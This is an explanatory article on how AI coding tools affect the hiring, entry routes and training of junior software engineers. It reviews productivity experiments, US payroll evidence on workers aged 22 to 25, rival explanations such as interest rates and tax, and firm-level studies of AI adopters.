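# Junior software engineers and AI: hiring, entry requirements and training

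## How people became software engineers, and which tasks AI now does

A junior software engineer is someone in the first few years of paid work on software. Employers have traditionally recruited juniors from universities and from shorter, less formal training, given them small, clearly specified tasks, and had senior colleagues correct their work. Since 2022, AI tools have become able to do more and more of those tasks. Employment of the youngest American developers has fallen over the same period, and economists disagree about how much of the fall AI caused. Because senior engineers start out as juniors, firms that hire and train too few juniors now may lack experienced engineers later, a risk called the apprenticeship problem.

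### A beginner's work

Ju, Sajnani and colleagues (2021), in *A Case Study of Onboarding in Software Teams*, interviewed 32 developers who had just joined a team at Microsoft and 15 managers who had just taken on a new developer, then surveyed 189 other developers and 37 other managers. One manager described a typical plan. In the first week, the newcomer fixes simple bugs or changes configuration settings, mainly to learn how the team gets a change into the product. The newcomer then spends two or three weeks on small bugs and simple features, and three to nine months on more bugs and features in one part of the system, before designing a feature. Of the managers surveyed, 86% said they started juniors on simple tasks and moved them to complex ones, compared with 49% for senior newcomers. Fewer than one in twenty of the managers who received the survey answered it, so the percentages are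 rough, but the interviews support the same pattern.

Routine programming is well-specified coding work whose result is easy to check, such as small features, bug fixes and tests (short programs that check whether other code works correctly). A junior engineer submits this work as a "pull request", a proposed change to the shared code. Another engineer, often a more senior one, reads the proposal, asks for corrections and approves it before it becomes part of the product.

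Newcomers learned through their work. Ju and colleagues counted 61 tasks in their interviews and found that 41 had led to learning. Of the 18 newcomers who had a mentor, 14 found the mentor helpful, partly because they could ask stupid questions. *Redefining the Software Engineering Profession for AI*, an essay from the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, describes a bargain in which firms hired beginners to add capacity for simple fixes, and the beginners got to know the code by making them.

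The first job has always involved more than writing code. *Struggles of New College Graduates in their First Software Development Job* (Begel and Simon, 2008) reports on 85 hours spent observing eight graduates during their first six months at Microsoft. According to notes on Begel's conference talk in Third Bit's blog post *The Struggles of New Graduates* (2008), the graduates read far more code than they wrote, spent much more effort reproducing and sorting bug reports than fixing the bugs, and had trouble mainly because of poor communication. A tool that writes code therefore takes over less of a junior's week than the job title suggests, although it does take over the part that the employer could most easily see and count.

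### The ways in

The usual route into software engineering was a university degree. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers* lists a bachelor's degree as the typical entry-level education, with no previous work in a related occupation, and suggests that students get some experience through an internship. It lists the on-the-job training needed as "none", but that category covers only the training needed to reach basic competence. The nine-month plans that Microsoft's managers describe are for learning one company's code, customers and habits, which a degree can't teach.

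An employer cannot tell from a degree where someone learned to program. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, found in its large *2024 Developer Survey* that 66% of developers held a bachelor's or master's degree but only 49% had learned to code at school. At least one in six therefore had a degree but had learned to program somewhere else.

People without a relevant degree had other ways in:

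- A bootcamp is an intensive course, often lasting a few months, that teaches practical programming and usually offers help with finding a job. Results have varied a good deal between schools and years.
- Self-study means online courses, books and personal projects. The candidate then shows employers a portfolio of finished programs, which serves as a signal of ability as long as a weaker candidate would struggle to produce it.
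- In a formal apprenticeship the employer hires the learner at the outset and combines paid work with structured training toward a recognized qualification.

Who pays, and how much, depends on the route. A student or bootcamp pupil pays before any employer has made a commitment, while an apprentice's employer commits before knowing how good the apprentice is. All of these routes led to much the same first job, which was made up of routine programming.

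### What coding agents do, and what people do

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of AI programming tools by how much the machine does between human decisions. Autocomplete tools, beginning with GitHub Copilot in June 2022, suggest the next lines as the programmer types. Coding agents, which write, run and correct code over many steps with little human input, appeared from early 2025. Some work alongside an engineer who watches and approves, while others work alone. An engineer can assign a task to GitHub's autonomous agent the same way they would assign it to a colleague. The agent starts a computer in the cloud, then does what a junior engineer might have done in 2021: it finds the relevant code, edits it, runs the tests and submits a draft pull request.

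The agents have improved quickly. In June 2026, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reported that the leading models could do software tasks that would take a person hours. By the end of the year, the strongest could often complete a day's work or more. Most programmers now use AI in some form. In Stack Overflow's surveys, the share of developers who use AI tools rose from 44% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025 (*A look back before we look forward*, 2026).

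Software engineering is partially automated, meaning that AI does some of the tasks and people do the rest. People still decide what to build, judge and review the result, and are responsible for it when it fails. Anthropic studied how people and its coding agent, Claude Code, divided the work in about 400,000 interactive sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A classifier listed the meaningful decisions in each session and attributed each one to the person or the agent. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as which approach to take and what counts as finished. Claude made about 80% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write. Over the seven months, the share of sessions devoted to fixing broken code, a common task for beginners, fell from 33% to 19%.

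Results varied with the user's expertise, which matters for juniors. Claude read each transcript and rated the user's expertise in the task on a five-point scale from novice to expert, based on how precisely the person gave directions, what they asked the agent to verify, and who corrected whom. A session counted as a "verified success" if the classifier judged that the person had achieved their aim and also found hard evidence, such as passing tests. Anthropic compared sessions of the same kind, month, subject and estimated value. Novices reached verified success in 15% of sessions, and users rated intermediate or higher did so in 28 to 33%. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up with no code written in 19% of cases, compared with 5 to 7% for the others.

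Most of the gain came from moving from novice to intermediate, and deep mastery added only a little more. Expertise here meant understanding the problem, which is not what a computing degree certifies. An accountant who has never used Python but knows exactly which rules a bookkeeping script must enforce ranks as an expert at that task. In sessions that produced code, people in software occupations reached verified success 34% of the time and people in other occupations 29%. For a junior engineer, a working grasp of the problem helps a lot and may take less than a career to acquire, but the ability to write code, which used to set the junior apart from the accountant, now counts for much less.

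For these figures, the same family of models did the work, rated the user's expertise and graded the outcome. Asking for tests makes a user look more expert, and the tests then serve as evidence of success, so part of the link between expertise and success may come from the scoring. Anthropic also could not see whether anyone went on to use the code, and it left out sessions that ran without a person involved.

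### Why more productive programmers need not mean more jobs

Productivity is output per hour of work. If a tool lets each engineer finish 26% more tasks in the same time, the existing workload takes only about 79% as many hours, and employment holds steady only if the firm finds 26% more work worth doing. A measured productivity gain is therefore not enough to predict what happens to jobs. AI is a substitute for a group of workers if it lowers demand for their labor, and a complement if it raises that demand. It can substitute for one group and complement another on the same team.

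*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, the consultancy Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. Each company gave randomly chosen developers earlier access to GitHub Copilot, then still an autocomplete tool. Many developers with access did not use it, so the researchers used the random offer to estimate the effect on those who adopted Copilot because of the offer. Those developers completed 26.08% more pull requests a week, with a standard error of 10.3 points, which puts the plausible range at roughly 6% to 46%. The journal *Management Science* has since published the paper with the headline figure unchanged.

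Less experienced developers seem to have gained more, but only Microsoft supplied the data to check. Junior developers there raised their output by 21 to 40%, depending on the measure, and senior ones by 7 to 16%. The gap was 40% against 7% for pull requests, but the estimates are so noisy that chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in eight. A study in *Science*, summarized in Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*, found that less experienced developers used AI most but the productivity gains went to experienced ones. It covered more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 developers on GitHub, the site where programmers store and share code. The *Science* study did not assign AI at random, and public GitHub projects differ from a company team, where a manager picks suitable tasks and a senior colleague catches mistakes.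 Neither result is strong enough to rely on heavily.

Newer tools have much larger effects on the amount of code, but only modest effects on finished software. Demirer and colleagues followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers, comparing each one who adopted a tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. With all three generations of tools in use, commits (saved bundles of code changes) rose by 180%, projects by 50%, and releases (versions packaged for people to use) by only 30%. They also found more new apps in four large app marketplaces, but no rise in total use.

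This was not a randomized experiment, so some of the measured increase may come from people adopting a tool just as they were about to get busy. The researchers matched developers on their previous twelve weeks of activity to limit this problem, but their estimate for autocomplete alone, 36% more commits, is still well above the 14% from the experiments at Microsoft and Accenture, the two companies that supplied figures for commits. If the method does overstate AI's effect, the true rise in releases would be even smaller.

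Their explanation is that people are the bottleneck. In their model software passes through stages, from lines of code up to releases, and each stage combines what comes up from below with fresh effort, such as review. If AI multiplies the output of one stage by $A$ while human effort at the next stage stays fixed, output at that next stage grows by the factor

$$\left[\theta A^{\rho} + (1-\theta)\right]^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}.$$

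Here $\theta$ is the weight of the material from below, and $\sigma$, the elasticity of substitution, measures how easily that material can replace human effort. The two replace each other fairly well when $\sigma$ is above 1, but each is of limited use without more of the other when it is below 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate $\sigma$ at 0.25, which makes $\rho$ equal to −3. If $\theta$ is one half, a value chosen only for illustration, doubling the code with human effort unchanged raises the next stage's output by 21%. Multiplying the code by ten raises output by 26%, which is about the most that any amount of code could add.

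AI-written code is a strong complement to human work later in development, such as review, which senior engineers have mostly done. Suppose a team needs 400 junior hours of routine coding and 200 senior hours each month. If AI removes 300 of the junior hours and adds 60 senior hours of checking, the team then needs 100 junior hours and 260 senior hours.

| Hours per month | Before AI | With AI, same output | With AI, four times the output |
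|---|---|---|---|
| Junior | 400 | 100 | 400 |
| Senior | 200 | 260 | 1,040 |

With output unchanged, the team works 360 hours instead of 600. Output per hour rises by two thirds, demand for senior labor rises by 30%, and demand for junior labor falls by three quarters. Junior hours would return to 400 only if output quadrupled. That would require customers who want four times as much software and 1,040 senior hours, more than five times what the team had. If output rose by 30%, as releases on GitHub did, the team would need 130 junior hours.

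The example's weak point is its assumption that only seniors can check code. If juniors could do the 60 hours of checking just as well, the team would need 160 junior hours at unchanged output. Output would then have to rise to two and a half times its old level to bring junior hours back to 400, with senior hours at 500. That is still a lot of growth, but how much work juniors lose depends heavily on how soon they can judge code they did not write.

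### Counting jobs

Evidence about juniors comes from counts of employment, hires and vacancies, which can diverge. Employment is the number of people in jobs at a given moment. Hires are the people who start jobs during a period. A vacancy is an advertised job, which may not lead to a hire.

If a company with 1,000 engineers loses 100 a year and normally hires 100 to replace them, a hiring freeze cuts hires by 100% at once but employment by only 10% after a year. The effect on total employment is therefore small and delayed. It appears much sooner among the youngest workers, because few of them already have jobs at these companies. Vacancies are an even less precise measure of hiring, because one advertisement may fill ten jobs and a company may leave another online with no firm intention of filling it. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 1.9 million American software developers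 and testers in 2024 and projected about 129,200 openings a year over the following decade. Only about 29,000 of those come from growth, and the rest replace workers who leave. The total doesn't show how many openings would be available to beginners.

Knowing that a count fell is not the same as knowing why. The method that economists most often bring to this problem is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one over the same period. With invented numbers:

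- Junior engineers, affected by AI: 100 jobs before, 84 after, a change of −16.
- A comparison group, unaffected: 100 jobs before, 94 after, a change of −6.

The estimated effect of AI is −16 minus −6, or −10. This is accurate only if, without AI, the engineers would have seen the same change as the comparison group. If rising interest rates hit software companies harder than other employers in the same years, the estimate would include that damage as an effect of AI. Researchers usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends beforehand, which helps but cannot rule out another shock that arrives at the same time as AI.

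The three company experiments offer a rare check on the accuracy of difference-in-differences, because Cui and colleagues compared its results with those from random offers of the AI tool to the same developers. Difference-in-differences put the gain in pull requests at 6%, while the random offers put it at 26%. At Accenture, difference-in-differences gave the higher estimate, 53% against 18% from the experiment. Some of the gap may be a real difference in effects, since difference-in-differences covers everyone who adopted the tool and the experiment covers only those who adopted it because of the offer. The 6% also falls just inside the experiment's margin of error. Studies of junior employment have to rely on comparisons like difference-in-differences, because nobody can assign AI at random across a whole labor market.

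## US payroll records: employment of workers aged 22 to 25

Much of the American argument about juniors and AI starts from the payroll records of ADP, which runs payroll for firms that employ more than 26 million US workers. ADP gave economists at Stanford University anonymized monthly data on some of those workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses the data to follow employment by age and occupation up to June 2026. The study first appeared in August 2025, and the August 2026 version changed both the data processing and the main estimate.

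The main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month. It is a balanced panel, meaning it includes only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026. This keeps ADP's gains and losses of customers from looking like hiring and firing, but it also excludes every company founded after January 2021. The panel leans toward larger firms and includes very few with fewer than ten employees, so it misses most startups.

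The researchers ranked occupations by AI exposure, a score for how much of an occupation's work AI could do, and split the ranking into fifths. The scores come from Eloundou and colleagues (2024), who used GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, to rate the tasks in each occupation. The most exposed fifth includes software developers, accountants, customer service representatives and receptionists, while the least exposed includes housekeepers, plumbers and home health aides. The fifths have about the same number of occupations but different numbers of workers. The two most exposed fifths employed about 57% of the sample's 22-to-25-year-olds in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. The study measures changes from that month.

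About 30% of the records have no job title. The researchers filled in missing titles where they could, using the same worker's title in other months. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth was 12% lower in June 2026 than in November 2022 with those titles included, and 8% lower without them.

The paper reports six facts:

1. There is no sign of widespread job loss from AI. Employment in the panel rose about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.
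2. Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in exposed occupations is 19% below where it would be if it had kept pace with employment of the same age group in less exposed ones. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.
3. The gap has widened, from 15% in July 2025.
4. It comes from fewer hires, with no rise in departures.
5. The falls are mostly in occupations where people use AI to do tasks outright. Where AI mainly assists people, employment is flat or rising.
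6. Employers have adjusted the number of people they employ and have left base pay largely alone.

### Where the 19% comes from

Employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew about 10% in the other three. Suppose that the exposed occupations began with 1,000 young workers. They now have 890, and would have had 1,100 if they had grown like the rest. The gap is

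$$1 - \frac{0.89}{1.10} \approx 0.19,$$

or 210 missing workers out of 1,100. Nearly half of the 210 are jobs that exposed occupations never added, as opposed to jobs that disappeared. The gap can therefore widen for reasons that have nothing to do with programmers. If hospitals and care agencies took on more young aides next year, the figure would rise even if every software company hired as before.

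The total barely moves because the group is small. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022 in the sample used by Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), a public tracker built on the same kind of ADP records. Monthly updates suggest that the decline has continued. In *Canaries Dashboard*, Richardson reported that this age group's employment in highly exposed jobs was 4.3% lower in June 2026 than a year before, the 33rd consecutive month of contraction. In July, Richardson put the fall at 3%.

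The earlier headline figures, 13% and 16%, came from a different calculation, so 13, 16 and 19 are not three points on one rising line. They came from a regression, which Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran separately for each age group:

$$\log E[y_{f,q,t}] = \alpha_{f,q} + \beta_{f,t} + \gamma_{q,t}$$

Here $y_{f,q,t}$ is the number of workers of that age that firm $f$ employs in exposure fifth $q$ in month $t$. The term $\alpha_{f,q}$ captures the firm's usual staffing in that fifth, and $\beta_{f,t}$ captures anything that changed the firm's employment of that age group across all fifths that month. The term $\gamma_{q,t}$ is the remaining change in fifth $q$ since November 2022, relative to the least exposed fifth. If a firm cuts its young staff by 10% in every fifth, $\beta$ absorbs the cut and $\gamma$ stays at zero.

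| Figure | Data to | Comparison, workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 13% | July 2025 | Most exposed fifth against least exposed, within the same firms |
| 16% | September 2025 | Most exposed fifth against least exposed, within the same firms |
| 15% | July 2025 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, all firms pooled |
| 19% | June 2026 | Two most exposed fifths against the other three, all firms pooled |

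Brynjolfsson and colleagues now emphasize the pooled comparison because it requires no modeling choices. The regression result has also weakened. Under the sample rules of the August 2025 release, the estimated fall for the most exposed fifth of jobs was 11.7 log points at the time (a log point is close to one percent). Applying the same rules to the new data gives 5.3, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The estimated fall for the second most exposed fifth rose from 10.5 to 12.8 log points. The researchers disclose these results in an appendix, but a reader who sees the headline figure rise from 13% to 19% would not guess that the regression, the stricter test, now shows a smaller fall for the most exposed jobs.

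The regression includes only firms with workers in every fifth of AI exposure. This excludes pure software companies, which employ no one in low-exposure jobs such as moving or housekeeping. The regression is therefore better evidence about programmers at banks and manufacturers than about those at software firms.

### Software developers

The 19% figure covers every occupation in the two most exposed fifths, from bank tellers to lawyers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues also track developers separately by age. In slides for a January 2026 conference, they reported that employment of developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen 20% since late 2022, using data to September 2025. The online appendix of August 2026 extends the series to June 2026 in a chart but doesn't state a new figure. On its dashboard in July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab described large declines at ages 22 to 25, modest declines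 in the next-youngest groups, and growth among older developers.

The number of young developers employed fell by 20%, compared with 11% for young workers across exposed occupations, and the developers' fall happened over a shorter period. The 19% gap is not comparable with the 20% because it is a difference, not a fall in headcount.

Age is an imperfect measure of whether a worker is junior. A 32-year-old bootcamp graduate in a first programming job counts as older here, and a 25-year-old with four years' experience counts as young. If employers are turning away career changers, the figures for workers aged 22 to 25 will not show it.

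Developers are also a slight exception on pay. Base pay for those aged 22 to 25 grew somewhat faster than for older developers after ChatGPT's release, though the difference had shrunk by 2026. This could have happened without strong demand for young developers, because average pay would rise if firms mostly stopped hiring their lowest-paid engineers, even if nobody got a raise. The pay records also exclude bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a software engineer's earnings.

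### Fewer hires, not more departures

Brynjolfsson and colleagues count a hire when someone appears on a firm's payroll who was not there the month before, and a separation when someone disappears from it. They divide each twelve-month total by the group's employment a year earlier. Both rates have fallen since 2022 at every age and level of AI exposure. For young workers, the drop in the separation rate was no smaller in the top fifth for AI exposure than in the bottom fifth, whereas a wave of layoffs in exposed jobs would have raised the rate there. The employment gap between these groups came from hiring, so young developers have more difficulty getting a first job than keeping it.

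Slower hiring quickly reduces employment in this age group because people leave it when they turn 26. Suppose a company hires 100 developers a year at age 22 and nobody quits, so it has 400 developers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 73 a year, it has 319 after three years, a fall of 20%. A sustained cut of about a quarter in hiring would therefore produce the drop in young developers over roughly three years. Real developers quit and start at different ages, so this is only a rough guide.

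One objection is that a general hiring slowdown would produce the same pattern, because exposed jobs more often require a degree, so more people enter them at 22 or later and depend on being hired at that age. The researchers reply that they find a similar divergence in occupations that don't require a degree and among workers aged 18 to 21, where hiring rates in exposed and unexposed jobs normally differ less. They also cite contrasting evidence from Hyman and colleagues (2026), who found suggestive signs of more layoffs among exposed, college-educated workers in California.

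### Codified and tacit knowledge

The proposed explanation for why employers would stop hiring beginners but keep experienced staff is that the two groups have different kinds of knowledge. Codified knowledge is formal, written knowledge that people can learn from courses, textbooks and manuals. Tacit knowledge comes from practice, mentoring and repeated exposure to real situations. Language models learn from text, so they should replace codified knowledge well but tacit knowledge badly. Experienced workers with plenty of tacit knowledge become more productive when they can easily get codified knowledge from a model.

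A new computing graduate knows the syntax of a language, the standard algorithms and how to read documentation. A senior engineer also knows which customers rely on an odd feature and what tends to break when someone changes the billing system. If the explanation is right, AI reduces the value of what juniors know on their first day but does little to reduce the value of what they would have learned by their fifth year.

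To test this, the researchers had an AI model, GPT-5.4-mini, rate 7,514 job titles from 1 to 10 on each kind of knowledge. Their instructions gave programming as an example of codified knowledge, and coaching, judgment and complex problem solving as examples of tacit knowledge. Young workers' employment grew more slowly in occupations with high codified scores, and older workers' employment grew faster in occupations with high tacit scores. The result for older workers holds after adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation, but the result for young workers does not. The test therefore can't show whether young workers' employment grew more slowly because AI replaces what schools teach or because jobs for graduates have been scarce.

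A second test uses Anthropic's Economic Index, which classifies conversations with the AI model Claude. A conversation counts as automation if the user hands over a task or keeps pasting in error messages until the code works. It counts as complementary if the user refines a draft with Claude, learns something or has their own work checked. With the other usage measures held fixed, employment of workers aged 22 to 25 grew about 10 percentage points less in occupations one standard deviation higher on automation. The gap was about 4 points at ages 26 to 30 and under 1 point at ages 41 to 49. More complementary use was associated with about 2 points more growth for workers in their forties and no measurable difference for young workers.

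The researchers call this age pattern their most direct evidence on mechanism, and it is more specific than anything the rival explanations predict. But these figures use the March 2025 release of the index, which came well after employment had begun to diverge. It shows how people were using Claude in each occupation around that time, which may differ from what employers were reacting to in 2023.

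### Rival explanations

Other changes also affected young workers and software companies in these years. To test whether some of these explained the results, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated how employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in each occupation from November 2022 to June 2026. They then estimated the difference between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, before and after adjusting for their other features. These estimates use a smaller panel of firms that goes back to January 2018.

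| Adjusted for | Most exposed minus least exposed (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Whether the work can be done from home | −17.3 | 4.0 |
| Share of job advertisements offering remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| Interest rates, degrees and remote advertisements together | −8.0 | 5.7 |

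**Interest rates.** The US Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. Expensive borrowing discourages hiring, and software companies often spend for years before they make money. Adjusting for interest rates barely changes the results, because the occupations most sensitive to rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. However, the measure of sensitivity relies on rate changes before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. It may miss how the 2022 increases affected office work, and it doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones.

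Technology companies over-hired in 2021 and 2022 and then cut back. If this fully explained the gap between the most and least exposed fifths, the gap should shrink when technology is excluded from the data. In the panel that starts in 2021, the gap is 19.3 points, compared with 19.0 without computer occupations and 16.6 without technology firms.

That is a good defence of the 19% figure, since it means that young accountants and receptionists are losing ground too. But removing software developers from the data cannot show why their own employment fell, and over-hiring may explain a good part of it. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) accept the general point in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, where they call the fall in young developers' employment "a consequence of various factors".

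**Tax.** From 2022, a change to Section 174 of the US tax code stopped companies from deducting research costs, including software development, in the year they paid them. A company could owe tax on money it had already spent on engineers' salaries. The researchers again reply that the gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, and this reply has the same weakness as before. The growth in older developers' employment counts somewhat against tax as the main cause, because the rule made engineers of every age more expensive, but it isn't decisive, because companies that want to save money often stop hiring before they lay anyone off.

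Juniors may be harder to train remotely, and work that people can do from home can often move to another country. Lambert and Schindler (2026), using online professional profiles and job advertisements, found that exposure to remote work explains the decline in junior hiring that otherwise seems linked to AI exposure. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues ran nearly the same regression on the ADP data, including remote work strengthened the link to AI, while the link to remote work faded. The conflict seems to come from the data or from how the studies define a junior, one by age and the other by job seniority.

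The gap also appears in jobs that people can't do from home, such as receptionist and bank teller, so offshoring cannot explain all of it. But this test again excludes software, which is among the easiest kinds of work to send abroad.

**Trends that predate ChatGPT.** Occupations exposed to AI did unusually well in the pandemic. Among young workers, the most exposed fifth gained about 13 points on the least exposed between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, and has since lost about 30. The first 13 points of that loss returned the relative position to its old level by November 2022, and the other 17 took it well below. If the decline were only a return to normal, it should have stopped then, but it continued for more than three years longer.

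The timing of the decline is still hard to explain by AI alone. In their within-firm regression, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the decline became significant only in 2024, and they concluded that other factors probably caused at least part of the earlier fall. Coding agents arrived only in early 2025, so AI tools were much weaker during at least the first year of the decline in young developers' employment. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab also notes that Tucker (2026) found a drop in early-career hiring in exposed industries just after ChatGPT's release, but that some of the trends may have begun earlier.

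**Education.** Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the estimate to about 9 points and leaves it only marginally significant. In the panel that starts in 2021, the same adjustment cuts the estimate from 19 points to 6, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If something other than AI hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic, the adjusted estimates are better. If AI hurts graduates because it replaces what they learned in college, the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, and the unadjusted estimates are better.

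The paper treats the two as ends of a range, which seems right. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates, so there is hardly any unexposed graduate work for comparison. In occupations where at least 70% of workers have degrees, young people's employment fell at every level of exposure, with only small differences between levels. But in occupations with few graduates, employment fell in the most exposed jobs and rose in the least exposed, so poorer schooling can't be the full explanation either.

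The American Community Survey, a large survey that the Census Bureau runs every year, shows a much smaller gap than the ADP payroll records. Between 2022 and 2024, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew 2.2 points less in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, a difference within the margin of error. The gap in the ADP records over the same period is 13.2 points. Most of the discrepancy comes from education, health and public administration, where the survey shows young people's employment growing much faster in exposed jobs than in unexposed ones. A change in how the Census Bureau weights respondents may explain part of it, but using raw counts only raises the survey's gap to 4.7 points.

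The ADP data and the survey agree closely for professional, information and financial services, which include the software industry, at 23.1 and 21.3 points respectively. The 19% is therefore a poor estimate for the whole country but a more believable one for office work. The government's monthly survey reaches too few software developers aged 22 to 25, only 23 to 48 each month, to check the developer series.

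### Why the researchers call the facts descriptive

Comparing exposed with unexposed occupations has the usual weakness of difference-in-differences. The two groups differ in pay, education, industry and much else, and adjustments remove only the measured differences. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) say in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* that they cannot yet answer definitively whether AI is the cause.

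The exposure score is also assigned by occupation, so it is the same for a company that gave every engineer a coding agent and one that banned them. ADP's records don't identify the firms, so the researchers cannot match them to data on who adopted AI. As a rough substitute, they grouped states by how much their workers use Claude. Employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell about 19% in the states with the highest use, and fell least in the states with the lowest use. States with heavy use may also have more technology companies, so a better test would compare firms that adopted AI with firms that did not.

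## Firms that adopted AI, in the United States and Denmark

Brynjolfsson and colleagues could compare occupations, but not firms that use AI with firms that don't. Two other studies compared firms and reached different results. Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025, revised May 2026) found in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change* that junior employment at American firms that adopted AI fell about 9% relative to other firms. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) found in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* that young workers' share of jobs changed no differently at Danish workplaces that encourage AI use than at other workplaces.

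### American firms that advertised for AI integrators

Hosseini and Lichtinger, both at Harvard University, used LinkedIn profiles from the data company Revelio Labs. The profiles cover about 65 million workers at 281,111 US firms from 2015 to March 2025. The researchers define "junior" by job level, whereas the ADP study used age. Revelio's algorithm assigns each position one of seven levels based on the job title and the worker's career history and age, and the researchers count the bottom two levels as junior. Career changers in their thirties can therefore count as juniors, unlike in the ADP study.

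The researchers counted a firm as an adopter if it had ever advertised for a "GenAI integrator", someone hired to build generative AI into the firm's work. They searched nearly 200 million job advertisements for words such as "ChatGPT" and "LLM", then had a language model pick out the integrator jobs from about 600,000 matches. They found 10,433 adopters, which made up 3.7% of the firms but had 16% of the jobs. A company that buys every engineer a coding agent but never advertises for an integrator counts as a non-adopter.

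Junior employment moved in parallel at firms that adopted AI and firms that did not from 2015 to 2022. It then fell at adopters, and after six quarters it was about 9% lower relative to non-adopters. Senior employment had been growing faster at adopters for years and continued to do so.

Some adopters may simply have had a bad year, so the researchers also compared juniors with seniors inside each firm. Let $J$ and $S$ be the logarithms of junior and senior employment, $A$ the adopters, $N$ the non-adopters, and $\Delta$ the change since late 2022. The estimate is then

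$$(\Delta J_A - \Delta S_A) - (\Delta J_N - \Delta S_N).$$

If an adopter shrank every team by 10%, the first bracket would not change. If employers everywhere turned away beginners, both brackets would change equally and the changes would cancel out. This estimate also reached about −9% after six quarters. It could still be wrong if something other than AI hurt juniors in particular at the kind of firm that adopts AI.

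### Hires and departures

The fall in junior employment came from reduced hiring. After the start of 2023, adopters hired about 4.0 fewer juniors a quarter than they would have if their hiring had followed the trend at non-adopters. Junior departures also fell, by about 1.1 a quarter, and promotions barely changed.

Hosseini and Lichtinger describe the drop in junior hiring at firms that adopted AI as about 80%, which greatly overstates it. They divide the drop, about four hires a quarter, by 5.06, the average number of junior hires per quarter at all firms, most of which are small non-adopters. Adopters hired about 30 people a quarter, about half of them juniors, so the drop is closer to 25% of their junior hiring. The smaller figure also fits the fall in junior employment. A net loss of 2.9 juniors a quarter adds up to about 17 over six quarters, or 8% of the roughly 225 juniors at an average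 adopter.

Junior hiring fell sharply at firms that adopted AI in all seven industries examined, including manufacturing, finance, education and health care, while senior hiring held steady or rose slightly. Across industries, the fall in junior employment was concentrated in the jobs most exposed to AI. The paper has no separate estimate for software developers. They are the most common highly exposed occupation in the information sector, at about 13% of its jobs, so the result for that sector is only indirect evidence about them. Hosseini and Lichtinger also cite Crane and Soto (2026), who found that employment growth in US programming occupations, counting workers of all ages, was about 3 percentage points lower after ChatGPT's release, even after allowing for industry-wide shocks.

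The researchers also looked at whether adopters had started giving juniors different work. They used a language model to match 355,013 job advertisements from 1,000 firms to a standard list of tasks. Tasks that AI can do became rarer in adopters' junior advertisements but not in their senior ones, though the estimate for juniors is only marginally significant. Tasks that had mostly appeared in senior advertisements did not move into junior ones, so the junior advertisements lost routine work without gaining harder work.

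### Which universities the juniors attended

To see whether a prestigious degree protected juniors, Hosseini and Lichtinger had a language model, GPT-4o-mini, rate universities from 1 (the global elite) to 5 (barely selective or unaccredited). They then estimated the fall in junior employment for each tier. The fall was largest for juniors from tier 3, universities with a solid national or regional reputation. It was smaller but still significant for tiers 2 and 4, and smallest for tiers 1 and 5.

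Differences in AI exposure can't explain the whole pattern. Juniors from elite (tier 1) universities are in the most exposed jobs, with an average score of 0.52, compared with 0.43 for tier 3 and 0.39 for tier 5. Lower exposure may help explain why tier 5 did better than tier 3, but if exposure were the only factor, tier 1 would have done worst. Employers may have kept hiring from elite universities because they expected those graduates to become good senior staff, or because they gave them less routine work. The data are insufficient to distinguish between these explanations.

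The ratings are for whole universities, and the estimates cover all occupations. A computer science graduate from a strong department at a mid-ranked university counts as tier 3, and employers may have treated that graduate differently from a marketing graduate of the same university.

### Why the fall began so early

Few firms had adopted AI when junior employment began to fall. Before 2023, only about 30 firms a month posted their first integrator advertisement, so about one in twenty of the eventual adopters had done so by the end of 2022. But the researchers put all eventual adopters in the adopter group from the start, and junior employment in that group began falling in the first quarter of 2023.

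Hosseini and Lichtinger suggest that ChatGPT changed what employers expected. A firm that thinks AI will soon do a junior's work may stop hiring now to avoid layoffs later. In their model, a firm that expects layoffs keeps hiring until the output of the last person hired is worth only as much as that person costs:

$$A_0 f'(n_0) = w_0 + c_h + \beta\phi.$$

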